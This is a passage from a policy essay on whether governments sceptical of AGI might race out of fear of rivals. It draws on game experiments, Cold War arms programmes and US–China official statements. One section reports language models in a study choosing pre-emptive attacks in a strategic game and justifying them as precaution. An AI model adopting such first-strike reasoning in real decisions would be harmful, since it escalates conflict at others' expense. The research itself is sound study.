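In a comparison planned in advance, Domingos and Han found no clear difference between the 60 and 90 per cent versions. They then looked for other patterns and found that a player's behaviour later in a race was associated with what the opponent had just done, whether the player was ahead or behind, and the player's own first choice.

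Participants' response to their opponent's last move fits the idea that one side's speed makes the other speed up. But Domingos and Han found this pattern by exploring the data, so another experiment should confirm it before anyone relies on it.

Choices in the game also don't show whether a player is motivated by fear or greed. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds and the maximum risk is 60 per cent. If both companies always choose safe development, each gets 59 points. If one company chooses unsafe development just once while its rival always chooses safe, it wins the whole prize at a setback risk of under 7 per cent and can expect about 103 points. A player may therefore choose unsafe development without fearing the opponent at all. Both players also know that there is a prize, so the game provides no evidence about sceptics who disagree over whether one exists.

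### Language models as players

Researchers have also put large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, in the players' seats. Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, ran 320 games with four models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In each period, every model chose to attack or do nothing, and the first attack ended the game. The instructions ranked attacking a peaceful opponent as the best outcome, followed by mutual peace, mutual attack and, last, being attacked while doing nothing. Each version ran 80 times:

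| Version | Share of games ending in an attack |
|---|---|
| Two players, length unknown | 65% |
| Three players | 81% |
| Two players, known to last ten periods | 100% |
| Two players who can send messages | 43% |

All the differences are in the direction theorists would expect, and the models' written reasoning often mentioned striking first as a precaution. Messages helped here too, though far less than three minutes of chat helped Khan's students. Some of the increase with three players is automatic, because there is one more player who might attack. The ranking also makes any single period a prisoner's dilemma, so greed as well as fear could explain the attacks. In the original two-player version, nearly all the attacks came in the first period, before either side had seen the other act.

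Pham and colleagues had models play the Domingos and Han race, but first checked whether they understood it. Models could recite the rules well and still lose track of the position or miscalculate the payoffs. Their later choices sometimes changed when the researchers gave them correct arithmetic or relabelled the possible answers, even though the game was the same. Models that chose unsafe development about equally often could respond quite differently to an opponent's moves.

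This is weak evidence about governments. The model was probably trained on many texts about the security dilemma, so its stated reasons for striking first may repeat the theory under test. Running the same model 20 times is also more like interviewing one person 20 times than interviewing 20 people. And if relabelling the answers can change a model's behaviour, an attack rate of 65 per cent may depend heavily on how Chupilkin worded the instructions. Chupilkin does not claim that the results generalise to states, and presents the method as a way to probe theories and generate hypotheses. That seems a fair use, since there would be some reason to doubt a theory that failed even with models trained on the literature about it.

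### From students to cabinets

Khan's students earned about £7 each, plus a small fee for turning up, while governments would have far more at stake. Larger stakes could change behaviour in either direction. A government has more reason than a student to think carefully, and can hire people to do it, but it also has more to fear from being the only one to hold back. The second version of Cabrales and colleagues' game suggests that people are more likely to end up choosing the safe option when they lose more from a mistake, and for governments the safe option would be racing.

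The effect of a change in the rules probably carries over to governments better than the level of aggression does. The experiments suggest that fear can make people act aggressively when they have nothing to gain from aggression alone, and that talking can help. A result of 26 students out of 40 does not show that 65 per cent of governments would race. Applying even the broader findings to governments needs some care, because students who chat anonymously for three minutes have no history of broken promises, no allies to impress and no voters.

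Experimenters also supply facts that governments would have to guess. Khan told every player exactly how many believers there were and what each type stood to gain, and the players knew that everyone had been told the same. Two governments considering AGI might disagree about all of this without knowing it. Laboratory games can test how people reason from agreed facts, but not the suspicions a government starts with, which come from its own history and intelligence reports.

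## Past arms programmes built on beliefs about a rival

Past arms programmes give some idea of where governments' suspicions about rivals come from and what they do in response. These programmes cannot show how often fear of a rival starts a race, because historians write more about weapons governments built than about ones they decided against.

A government can misjudge what its rival has or what its rival believes. In the late 1950s, many Americans thought the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. They were right that Moscow wanted such missiles but wrong about how many it had. By 1961, satellite photographs had shown that this "missile gap" did not exist. Photographs are much less help if a government misunderstands why its rival is building weapons.

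### The German atomic bomb

Refugee scientists in Britain and the United States first pressed for work on an atomic bomb because they feared Germany would build one. Until 1942 the American effort was mainly research into whether a bomb was possible. American scientists' fear of a German bomb peaked in mid-1942, just as they became convinced they could build one themselves. Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Chicago laboratory, wrote that June that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they should be dropping atomic bombs in 1943, a year before the American ones would be ready.

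Compton had no intelligence about German work. He assumed that German scientists had reached the same conclusion he had, and his warning also helped his case for a bigger programme. As in the global game, becoming more hopeful about the technology made him more afraid of the rival.

The Germans knew roughly what the Americans knew. But at about the same time they decided that a bomb would take an immense effort, which Germany could not manage, and that nobody else was likely to succeed either. They too assumed that the other side agreed with them.

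By the end of 1943, British intelligence had concluded that the German atomic bomb programme was making no progress. It could follow the physicist Werner Heisenberg's movements too easily, and it saw no sign of industrial work. General Leslie Groves, who directed the American project, replied in January 1944 that he could not treat this conclusion as final until someone explained the reports of German raw materials. In November 1944, an Allied mission searching captured laboratories and papers reported that Germany had no bomb and was not close to one. Groves seems to have remained unsure until the spring of 1945.

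Work on the American bomb continued anyway. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at Los Alamos, resigned in late 1944 because his reason for joining no longer applied, though the historian Wellerstein (2012) warns in *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)* that the usual story of his departure is too simple. Rotblat had already begun to doubt that Germany could win the race, since even the Americans were taking so long. But in an interview quoted by Underwood (2009) in *Joseph Rotblat*, he says he had stayed because he could not rule out that the Germans would find a shortcut.

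In *Rotblat Account*, Rotblat describes why colleagues who shared his original motive did not leave the project. Most often they said they were curious to see whether the bomb would work. Others hoped it would save American lives in the war against Japan, or worried about their careers. He also remembers Groves saying at dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviet Union, though he published this about forty years later and did not claim to recall the exact words. There is better evidence that planners considered targets other than Germany early on. Makhijani quotes Groves's summary of a meeting, held more than a year before the Normandy landings, at which the general view favoured dropping the first bomb on a Japanese fleet. One reason was that the Japanese were thought less likely than the Germans to learn from a bomb that failed to explode.

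Fear of Germany helped to start the Manhattan Project, but by 1944 the project no longer depended on it. Much of the money was already spent, and the government had found other uses for the bomb. In the earlier payoff table, this means that the remaining cost c had fallen and the expected value μ had risen. A government that began a crash AI programme out of fear, while doubting its value, could come to think it worthwhile in the same way. It might then carry on even if it learned that its rival had never been racing.

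By mid-1942 the Americans were convinced that a bomb was feasible and the Germans had chosen not to try very hard, so this was not a race between two countries that both doubted a bomb could be built. Earlier, when the Americans still had serious doubts, fear of a German bomb had led them to fund research but not yet a crash programme.

### The Soviet space shuttle

Soviet analysts correctly calculated that the American Space Shuttle would not save money, but they wrongly assumed that the Americans knew this too. NASA had promised that a reusable spacecraft would make launches much cheaper. Yuri Mozzhorin, who headed the leading Soviet space research institute, recalled in 1995 that the figures had looked very odd. The Americans had been putting less than 150 tons a year into orbit, and now they planned to launch 1,770 tons and bring 820 back. Because his institute calculated that the shuttle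 would save nothing, he concluded that it must have a military purpose, probably to carry experimental laser and particle-beam weapons into orbit and return them for adjustment.

According to *Target Moscow (part 2)*, the second part of an article in the online spaceflight magazine The Space Review, this reasoning wrongly assumed that the Americans had done the same sums and got the same answer. The Americans had fooled themselves about the savings they promised, but Soviet researchers took the promise for a lie meant to fool Moscow. More accurate costings would only have made the researchers more suspicious. A government that doubts AGI could make the same mistake if it calculated that a rival's data centres would never pay for themselves. It might infer a secret purpose when the rival's investors were merely too optimistic.

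The best-known Soviet study of the shuttle was by the mathematicians Dmitry Okhotsimsky and Yuri Sikharulidze. They argued that a shuttle launched from Vandenberg Air Force Base in California could dive into the atmosphere, drop a nuclear bomb on Moscow and return to base after a single orbit. The Space Review's *Target Moscow* lists several of their errors. They thought an American report had described the Defense Department as the shuttle's main future user, when it had described the department only as an important one. They were alarmed by flight plans that NASA had designed to avoid Soviet territory. They also ignored the position of the shuttle's cargo doors, which were on its back and could not open during re-entry.

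This study could not have persuaded the leadership to build Buran, the Soviet shuttle, although several veterans of the Soviet space programme later said it did. The government approved Buran on 17 February 1976, and the earliest known version of the study is dated 26 February. At most, it strengthened a commitment the leadership had already made. Gleb Lozino-Lozinsky, whose bureau was to build Buran's airframe, dismissed the study as nonsense.

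The decree supports a broader version of the story. The Soviet leadership seems to have wanted a shuttle mainly because the Americans were building one, without being sure what it was for. The decree's first aim was to counter the likely adversary's expanding military use of space, and it called for a payload close to the American shuttle's. Six institutes had reported in June 1974 that such a vehicle made little economic sense for the Soviet Union. 19FortyFive quotes Yuri Semenov, who worked on Buran's booster rocket, as saying that the military ordered the system and that "parity is needed".

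Buran has other possible explanations. The decree also called for experiments to help develop Soviet space weapons, so some officials may have wanted Buran for its own sake. The Pentagon was going to be a major customer for the American shuttle, so the Soviet Union had some reason for concern. Research institutes could also expect work from the project, and the mathematicians' institute gained a bigger role in it. Nearly all the evidence comes from memoirs and from histories by the organisations involved, and The Space Review cautions that Soviet intelligence assessments are still closed.

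If the Soviet Union built its Buran shuttle mainly out of fear, the choice was strange, because radars facing south would have been a more direct defence against a surprise attack on Moscow by the US shuttle. But a government that does not know what its rival's machine is for cannot design a specific defence against it, so copying the machine may look like the safest course.

American officials considered how their launches would look from Moscow. In 1978 William Perry, a senior Pentagon official, warned that northward launches from Florida could resemble a missile attack. He was arguing for a second launch site at Vandenberg, where Soviet analysts expected the attack to come from.

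The American shuttle's first flight in 1981 did little to settle the matter. Buran made its only flight, uncrewed, in 1988, and work on it continued until 1992. Sikharulidze still defended his conclusions in a memoir published in 2017.

The Soviet shuttle Buran shows that a government can fund an expensive programme even when it doubts the technology's stated purpose. The Soviet Union resembled a sceptic in a coordination game, since it would probably not have built a shuttle if the United States had not. But the United States wanted its shuttle for domestic reasons, not because it feared a Soviet one, so it would have gone ahead whatever the Soviet Union did.

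### Biological weapons after 1969

The arms control scholar Leitenberg (2014) writes in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* that the Soviet Union began developing biological weapons in about 1928, when no other country had a programme. Fear of the United States therefore cannot explain why the programme started. That fear could help to explain why Soviet leaders approved a huge expansion at the end of 1971, two years after President Nixon ended the American programme and a few months before both countries signed a treaty banning such weapons.

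The Americans destroyed their stocks of biological weapons in front of journalists and began to turn their laboratories over to cancer research. The Soviet health minister toured some of these laboratories in 1972 and complained that the visit was superficial. The KGB, the Soviet security service, told scientists in secret laboratories that the Americans were still developing biological weapons and that the Soviet Union had to do the same. It claimed that Washington had moved the work to universities and companies (Zilinskas 2016, *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*), which no tour of a closed army laboratory could disprove.

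The FBI and the US Army made the suspicion more plausible. Since 1965 they had been feeding the Soviet Union false information about American chemical and biological research. After Nixon's announcement they used a double agent to tell the Soviets that a secret weapons programme was continuing. The National Security Council and the CIA found out only in early 1971, and the deception ended by the middle of that year.

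Historians have not settled whether the deception affected Soviet policy. Leitenberg and Zilinskas wrote in their history of the programme that it "may have led to" the massive expansion of Soviet work on anthrax, a passage quoted in Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012). The Federation of American Scientists' summary of the book, *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, says more cautiously that the deception may have reinforced an existing belief. Two years later Leitenberg concluded from interviews with former officials and scientists that it had not influenced the decision to violate the treaty. Central Committee papers from 1986 to 1992 never mention the deception, but they date from long after the decision, and the papers from 1971 remain secret.

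Belief in an American programme may also have been weakest at the top. Zilinskas thinks the heads of the intelligence services must have known from their own sources that the Americans had stopped. But they did not necessarily tell the people below them, and military intelligence habitually exaggerated American strength to secure funding for weapons that generals and industry wanted.

Individual ambition probably mattered more than fear. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist with access to the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev, wanted money for genetic engineering, in which Soviet science was far behind. Former weapons scientists told Leitenberg and Zilinskas that he had little interest in biological weapons but knew that the party would fund weapons more readily than medicine. He could argue that the Pentagon was likely to use the new techniques. General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the existing weapons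 programme, had to answer colleagues who thought it useless now that the country had so many nuclear weapons. Claiming that the Americans had a hidden programme would have helped him defend his own.

Soviet officers may also have misread what Americans published. In 1970 an American army journal ran an article about "ethnic weapons", germs or chemicals that would harm only certain populations. An article in a Soviet military journal would almost always have had official approval, and Zilinskas suggests that Soviet readers assumed the same was true in the United States.

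Some Soviet planners also saw military uses for biological weapons. The General Staff, the armed forces' central planning body, thought the United States had the overall advantage in the early 1970s, and it worried about the long border with a hostile and populous China. These concerns further weaken the case that the programme came from fear of what the United States was doing in biology. The United States had given up biological weapons because it thought they had little military value. The Soviet programme continued from 1971 to 1992, although Soviet intelligence never located an American one during that time.

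### A rival's programme that nobody matched

When the United States and Britain discovered the size of the Soviet biological weapons programme, they did not restart their own. The director of a major Soviet laboratory defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme to British and American officials. By 1990 the Soviet Union had tested 13 agents with the means to deliver them, and its reserve factories were built to produce thousands of tons within a year of an order. Leitenberg counts as many as 15 occasions between May 1990 and July 1991 when British or American leaders and senior officials pressed Moscow to close the programme. Mikhail Gorbachev repeatedly denied that it existed.

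A senior insider had told these governments about their rival's programme, so they did not have to guess what it believed. If fear of a rival's weapons always led to an equivalent programme, these governments would have started one.

The United States and Britain most likely held back because a biological weapons programme would have added little to their safety. Both could retaliate with nuclear weapons, and the Soviet delivery systems could not reach the American mainland apart from Alaska. In the payoff table, the part of d that a matching programme could prevent was smaller than c. Britain was more exposed because Europe was within range, but it held back too. The treaty and the Soviet Union's weakness by 1990 probably also made diplomacy more attractive.

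Nixon's 1969 decision to give up biological weapons is a less certain example. The US government already had reason to suspect a Soviet programme. A Soviet marshal had boasted in 1938 of being ready to use bacteriological weapons, and in 1945 two captured German officers had told the Americans a great deal about Soviet laboratories. Nixon went ahead anyway, but it is unclear how worried his administration was about a possible Soviet programme.

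The same reasoning would not reassure a government that expected AGI to make its nuclear weapons useless.

### Chemical weapons and psychic powers

Of these cases, chemical weapons may be the closest to a race between two sides that both doubted the value of what they were building. General Andrian Danilevich, a senior Soviet strategist, said after the Cold War that the General Staff had regarded chemical weapons as secondary because nuclear weapons had made them much less important. The Soviet Union still matched every American type and built up thousands of tons, because it could not accept American superiority. He said the weapons were only for retaliation. At the time, senior American officials thought the Soviet Union was likely to use chemical weapons in a major war, even if NATO did not. Zilinskas attributes some of this concern to Soviet deception, which aimed to make Soviet forces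 look stronger than they were.

The Soviet side fits the description of a sceptic fairly well, since it saw little value in chemical weapons but would not let the United States have an advantage in them. The Americans also seem to have overestimated how much the Soviet Union valued these weapons. But evidence is lacking that American planners saw equally little value in them and built their own stocks only out of fear. Danilevich, a retired general, was also speaking in hindsight and had good reason to describe his side's weapons as defensive. And both sides knew that chemical weapons worked, so they were not racing for something that might not exist.

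Soviet psychic research may have grown partly out of a false report about American work. In February 1960 a French magazine reported that the American submarine *Nautilus* had received telepathic messages from shore. According to Center for Inquiry (1986), the story first aroused modern Soviet interest in parapsychology, the study of supposed psychic powers, and its author later admitted that he had fallen for a hoax. Scientific American's *U.S. and Soviet spooks studied paranormal powers* notes that a Leningrad institute had studied telepathy since the 1920s, so the story cannot have been the only cause.

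Reports of Soviet research into parapsychology then encouraged the Americans. IEEE Spectrum's *The Bunny, the Witch, and the War Room* calls the idea of Soviet spending a "self-reinforcing justification" for American spending. In 1972 a physicist told the CIA about Soviet experiments in moving objects with the mind, and its analysts saw films of them. This led to proposals for tests at the Stanford Research Institute in California. By November 1975 a secret CIA bulletin carried an item headlined "Soviets Possibly Lead US in Applied Parapsychology" (CIA, 1975).

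The evidence for a Soviet lead was poor. Analysts at the research organisation RAND compared the two countries' work and admitted that their information on the Soviet side came from an "impressionistic" sample and some unreliable travellers' reports. American specialists interviewed for Rensberger's *Gains in ESP Studies by Soviet Doubted* saw no sign that the Soviet Union had found anything new.

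So a false report about one country encouraged research in the other, and reports of that research then encouraged research in the first. Two sceptical governments might draw each other into a race for AGI in the same way. But some of the people involved in the psychic research were not sceptics. The 1975 CIA bulletin also stated that American laboratories had demonstrated paranormal phenomena. Federation of American Scientists' *STAR GATE [Controlled Remote Viewing]* says that the later American programme, in which psychics tried to describe distant targets, survived because a senator and a congressman were convinced that it worked.

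Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union started anything like a crash programme in psychic research. Modest research cost so little that even a very small chance that the other side had found something was enough to justify it, and the American work never expanded greatly. It ended in 1995, after a review found no proof that psychic powers had caused any of the results. The outside part of that review, American Institutes for Research's *An Evaluation of the Remote Viewing Program*, did not cover the programme's assessments of foreign research, so it did not settle whether the Soviet effort had ever justified the American one.

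## What Washington and Beijing appear to believe about each other

American and Chinese policy on AGI is too recent to have produced sources like the government decree and several memoirs that historians of the Soviet shuttle can use. Researchers have to infer what the two governments believe from official texts, budgets, leaders' speeches and the judgement of outside analysts.

Budgets are probably the best evidence of whether a government expects AGI to bring a decisive advantage soon, because a government that does should be willing to pay for it. But a small budget may only show that a government lacks money or chips. Official texts show what the leadership wants people to work on, but seldom how likely it thinks they are to succeed. Leaders choose their words for an audience, so their statements may not reflect what they believe. Analysts often interpret the same few texts, so agreement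 among them may add little evidence.

### What Beijing thinks of AGI

The Chinese term for AGI, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can also mean general-purpose AI, such as a chatbot that handles many kinds of task. Much of the disagreement about Chinese intentions is over which meaning officials have in mind when they use the term.

Johnson (2025), in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, argues that China's leaders are pursuing AGI in the ambitious sense of the term. Writing for the Jamestown Foundation, an American research organisation, he traces this goal to China's 2017 national AI plan, which included research on general AI models and theory. The city of Beijing and the science ministry backed a new institute for general AI in 2020, and other provinces later set up AGI competitions and subsidies. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Communist Party's inner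 leadership, that China should "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage" in AI. Johnson concludes that the Party wants both AGI and the widest possible use of ordinary AI, and sees no conflict between them.

CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, also thinks China is pursuing both. It points out that the Chinese state supports several routes to AGI at once, including brain-inspired AI and "embodied" AI, which learns through robots and other machines that act in the physical world.

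Some of Johnson's evidence is thin. He acknowledges that Xi did not use the term AGI in an important 2018 speech. He also says that AI+, the government's August 2025 plan for spreading AI through the economy, set targets linked to AGI. But Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that the plan never mentions AGI or superintelligence. None of the passages Johnson quotes from it contains the term, so his reading depends on counting AI agents and large models as steps towards AGI. The force of Xi's phrase "decisive opportunity" also depends partly on the translation. Elsewhere Johnson translates the same phrase as "gaining the upper hand and securing an advantage", which sounds much less like belief in a decisive prize.

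ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question* stages a debate between a believer and a sceptic about Chinese intentions in early 2025, and judges the sceptic's case stronger. The Politburo first used the term for AGI in spring 2023, soon after ChatGPT became famous. A few months later, an article in the *People's Daily*, the Party newspaper, explained the term as meaning AI that can do several tasks. The industry ministry then made AGI a funding priority alongside the metaverse, and asked for data centres with 1,024 advanced chips while American companies were building clusters of 100,000.

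Chinese spending was also much lower. Amazon alone spent $77.8 billion in 2024, while Alibaba planned to spend about $17.5 billion a year on computing. The Bank of China promised AI companies about $28 billion a year for five years, but that money was for the whole industry, including robotics and new materials.

The believer in the debate replies that China would build huge clusters if American export controls let it buy the chips. The sceptic answers that China added an estimated one million AI chips in 2024, enough for several such clusters, but spread them across many small ones. This is a reasonable point, though poor coordination between provinces and companies might also explain the spread.

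After the United States relaxed its controls on Nvidia's H200 chip, Beijing limited imports of it to help China's own chip industry, according to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*. A government that expected a decisive race within a few years would find it hard to justify turning down that computing power. But the decision would make sense for a government that expected AGI in twenty years, so it does not show that Beijing doubts AGI altogether.

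Kyle Chan, a China specialist at Brookings, describes Chinese policymakers as "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled" in the institution's *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026). He means that they think AI will transform the economy and want it used in factories, hospitals and government offices, but are not preoccupied with a moment when machines match people. Transformer also quotes Chan, so the case that China puts ordinary uses first has fewer independent sources than it seems to.

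The national Five-Year Plan of March 2026 made the ambitious reading more plausible by promising to explore paths towards AGI. Transformer takes the cautious wording as a sign that Beijing has not committed itself. However, Zilan Qian, in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, points out that the plan lists AGI separately from general-purpose large models, so officials can no longer use "AGI" to mean only those models. Qian calls Beijing "AGI-curious" and thinks the interest is coming from below. Scientists who want AGI describe their research in the language of AI+, and one of them, Zheng Nanning, briefed the Politburo at the April 2025 session.

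*Superpowers and AGI*, published in August 2026 by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, calls China's approach a messy mixture. AGI is rising on Beijing's list of priorities, but it does not guide Chinese AI as it guides Silicon Valley, and may never do so. This seems the fairest summary, because parts of the Chinese state plainly want AGI, but the leadership has not funded it as if it were close and would be decisive.

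According to Qian, many leading Chinese scientists expect AGI to come from machines that learn in the physical world, which would take much longer than the rapid software self-improvement that American laboratories expect. This complicates the models, because the global game assumes that both governments are estimating the same q. If they have different technologies in mind, an American breakthrough that raises Washington's estimate may leave Beijing's unchanged. Washington would then find it harder to guess Beijing's estimate from its own.

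Searching official texts for the term AGI may also miss work towards it. In February 2026 the Chinese company MiniMax said AI was writing 80 per cent of its new code. American laboratories would call this an early step towards self-improving AI, but MiniMax did not describe it that way, and its Chinese competitors regard MiniMax as a purely commercial business.

### What Washington thinks of AGI

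The congressional commission's 2024 call for a Manhattan Project for AGI shows that the idea had become respectable, but it reveals very little about what the president or his officials believed.

The evidence about the Biden administration is better. Transformer reports that after ChatGPT appeared, key officials grew concerned that AGI might come soon and suddenly, and that whoever built it first would gain lasting dominance. The administration responded mainly by restricting China's access to chips, which suggests that its fear of China winning was at least as strong as its hope of winning.

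Several of Donald Trump's officials rejected these ideas in 2025. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". David Sacks, then the White House's lead official on AI, defined winning the race as getting the world to run on American technology. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 opens by declaring a race for global dominance in AI, but it pursues dominance mainly by promoting the wide adoption of American products. A foreign official who read only the first line could easily conclude that the administration expects the winner to gain a decisive advantage.

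American officials' language became more dramatic in 2026. In June, a Brookings programme played recordings of Trump saying that AI might be bigger than the internet and of the interior secretary, Doug Burgum, saying that America could not lose the "AI arms race". David Edelman, who worked on technology in the Obama White House, told the programme that race talk in Washington is mostly a justification for policies that officials already want.

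By September the White House was calling AI "super intelligence", though not in the sense researchers use. ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) explains that Trump disliked the term AI and wanted a new name for the same thing. *US, China plan AI incident channel*, from the American government's broadcaster VOA, describes super intelligence as "commonly referred to as artificial intelligence" and calls Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, an "SI platform". The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports that Trump told a summit of Pacific leaders in November that Americans had invented SI and led the world in it, a claim that makes sense only if he meant existing AI.

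The new vocabulary is therefore poor evidence that Washington has become convinced about AGI. It could still mislead a foreign analyst who counted how often the word appeared in American speeches.

### Whether both are still sceptics

The premise that both governments are sceptical about AGI looks sounder for Beijing than for Washington. The evidence about Beijing fits a government that thinks AGI is possible, perhaps increasingly likely, but does not expect it soon. American officials have disagreed about AGI, and the clearest expressions of doubt date from 2025. They may well have changed their minds as the technology improved.

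It is also hard to say whether the United States is racing or holding, because companies make most of the decisions. The four largest American data centre companies announced about $650 billion of AI spending for 2026, while the Defense Department's request for AI was $1.8 billion in 2024. America's ordinary pace may therefore look to Beijing like a crash programme, even if the US government has never decided to start one.

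Private money can also remove a government's reason to hold back. In the main example, a government puts q at 2 per cent and a crash programme costs it 2. If private investors paid 60 per cent of that cost, the government's share would fall to 0.8, which is less than the 1 it expects to gain by racing alone. It would then race whatever its rival did, even though it was no more hopeful about AGI. This assumes that the government would control a prize won by a private company, which is doubtful. A sceptical Beijing would face an American programme that was going ahead anyway, as Soviet leaders did with the space shuttle.

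### How companies sold the race

American fears of losing an AI race date from China's 2017 plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Transformer's account of how companies used these fears draws on a paper its reporter was writing with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, and others.

In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project", and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook warned senators in 2018 that restricting uses of AI such as facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead. Alexandr Wang, whose company Scale AI sold services to the Pentagon, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times more on AI than the United States. Among companies, at least, American spending was far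 higher than Chinese spending in 2024. In January 2025 Wang took out a full-page advertisement in *The Washington Post* to tell Trump that America must win "the AI War". OpenAI's submission on the AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times, in support of proposals ranging from faster data centre construction to looser copyright rules.

Companies used the same story to argue for opposite policies. Anthropic wanted tighter limits on chip sales to China, while Nvidia, which makes the chips, said that America wins by selling to the world. A Chinese analyst could learn from this that invoking China is useful in Washington, but not what Washington believes.

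Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the race to a decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction" that could come true because people act on it. If American officials speed up because they think China is sprinting, Chinese officials may see the American effort and start to sprint. The best direct evidence for this is an anecdote. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the AI Action Plan came out. A Chinese participant said the plan's opening line made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety measures.

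One remark at a conference cannot show that Chinese policy changed. The companies may also have become less alarming by repeating themselves, since the hawkish outsider in Baliga and Sjöström's model frightens a rival only by choosing when to speak. But Beijing has more reason to listen when people from the companies join the government. For example, Michael Kratsios, one of Trump's senior AI appointees, used to be a managing director of Scale AI.

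A common reply is that the competition is real, regardless of who profits from saying so. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by VOA, says that the United States leads but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Transformer accepts that some people who warn of a race are sincere and have legitimate concerns.

In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin, who has spent 35 years building technology businesses in China, accepts that the two countries are competing but argues that AI has no finish line. The American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted four years, and he estimates that the gap between the best American and Chinese models has shrunk from about a year to two or three months. If he is right, the United States and China are competing over markets, military equipment and influence, all of which matter, but neither would lose everything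 by coming second.

Graylin also recommends the stag hunt as a model, but his stag is superintelligence, whereas in the models above it was mutual restraint. America hunts the stag alone while China collects hares by putting ordinary AI to use. A lone hunter never catches a stag, so on Graylin's version China could watch an American crash programme calmly, and nobody would need to race out of fear. He does not rely entirely on this model, because he thinks the military side of the rivalry is closer to a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

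### What each thinks the other wants

Americans have published at least two incompatible accounts of what China believes. OpenAI has described China as determined to overtake the United States by 2030, which implies that China is already racing. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, said in December 2025 that China did not strike him as "AGI-pilled". He thanked God for that and was afraid of what might happen if it changed.

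Neither OpenAI nor Ball was speaking for the government. Burgum and other officials have spoken publicly about competing with China, but not about what China expects from AGI. The intelligence assessments that would show what Washington believes about this are secret.

Chinese writing about American aims is also divided. Ren Zhengfei, the founder of Huawei, contrasts China's practical uses of AI with an American pursuit of AGI that he thinks is meant to answer philosophical questions about human and superhuman existence. He evidently takes the American interest in AGI to be genuine. In Tsinghua CISS's *Beyond the AI race* (2026), Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University describes one camp that treats AI as a strategic asset to be guarded with export controls and alliances, and another, including China, that treats it as a public good. She does not mention AGI. Her article first appeared through *China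 Daily*, a state newspaper for foreign readers, so it is at least as much evidence of how China wants to be seen as of what its leaders think.

These pictures would lead Beijing to expect different behavior from Washington. A rival that wants AGI will build as fast as it can, while one that mainly wants to keep China behind will restrict chips. The second kind of rival might do so even if it thought AGI was a fantasy, so China could fear it even if neither side believed in AGI.

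There is almost no evidence of third-order beliefs. In the ChinaTalk debate, the believer dismisses a Chinese vice-premier's promise to avoid "unrestrained international competition" as an attempt not to frighten the Americans. An American official who reasoned like this would find every Chinese expression of doubt suspicious. Qian disagrees, at least about the laboratories, and thinks they are not hiding anything. They build tools that are useful to them and have no reason to describe those tools in American terms.

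Published advice may mislead the other side too. CNAS recommends that the United States run an exercise on when and how it might stop China from developing AGI, and that it prepare to steal the technology if China gets it first. CNAS does not set American policy, but a cautious Chinese reader may not want to rely on that.

### Export controls as a sign of conviction

The United States first imposed broad controls on advanced chips for China in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT appeared. A Chinese analyst who took the controls as a sign that Washington believed in AGI would have been partly right. Transformer says that concern about AGI partly drove the Biden administration's containment policy, and some of the people behind the controls had thought about advanced AI for years. Jason Matheny, for instance, had studied existential risk at Oxford.

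Chips matter for weapons, surveillance and trade as well as for AGI, so a government that thought nothing of AGI might still restrict them. Suppose Beijing sees a 20 per cent chance that Washington believes in AGI. Suppose also that an American government that believes in AGI would restrict chips nine times out of ten, and any other American government seven times out of ten. If Washington restricts chips, Beijing should raise its estimate only to 24 per cent. If Washington allows sales, Beijing should lower its estimate to 8 per cent. So Beijing should learn more when Washington relaxes its controls than when it tightens them.

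Washington has recently both loosened and tightened its controls on China's access to American chips. It allowed sales of the H200, and in November 2026 Trump suggested that China might be able to buy Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips in two or three years, once better ones existed. That is an odd offer from a government that expects a decisive race before then. In the same week, his administration tightened the rules on Chinese companies' use of American chips abroad. According to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, exporters now need licences to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia and three other countries, though companies headquartered in the United States are exempt. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures.

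The controls have influenced Chinese behaviour, whatever they reveal about American beliefs. Chan says they slow Chinese laboratories in the short run and have pushed China to build a complete chip industry of its own. Edelman asks whether this is a self-fulfilling prophecy, in which American restrictions strengthened the nationalists in Beijing who wanted self-reliance, but adds that we may never know. China's first large state fund for semiconductors dates from 2014, eight years before the controls, so they cannot have created the ambition, though they may have made it much easier to fund. In any case, this would be a race for chips, which China could want for many reasons besides AGI.

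### One dialogue with two names

Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their officials to arrange further talks. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the first of these took place in September, as part of a round of trade negotiations in the United States.

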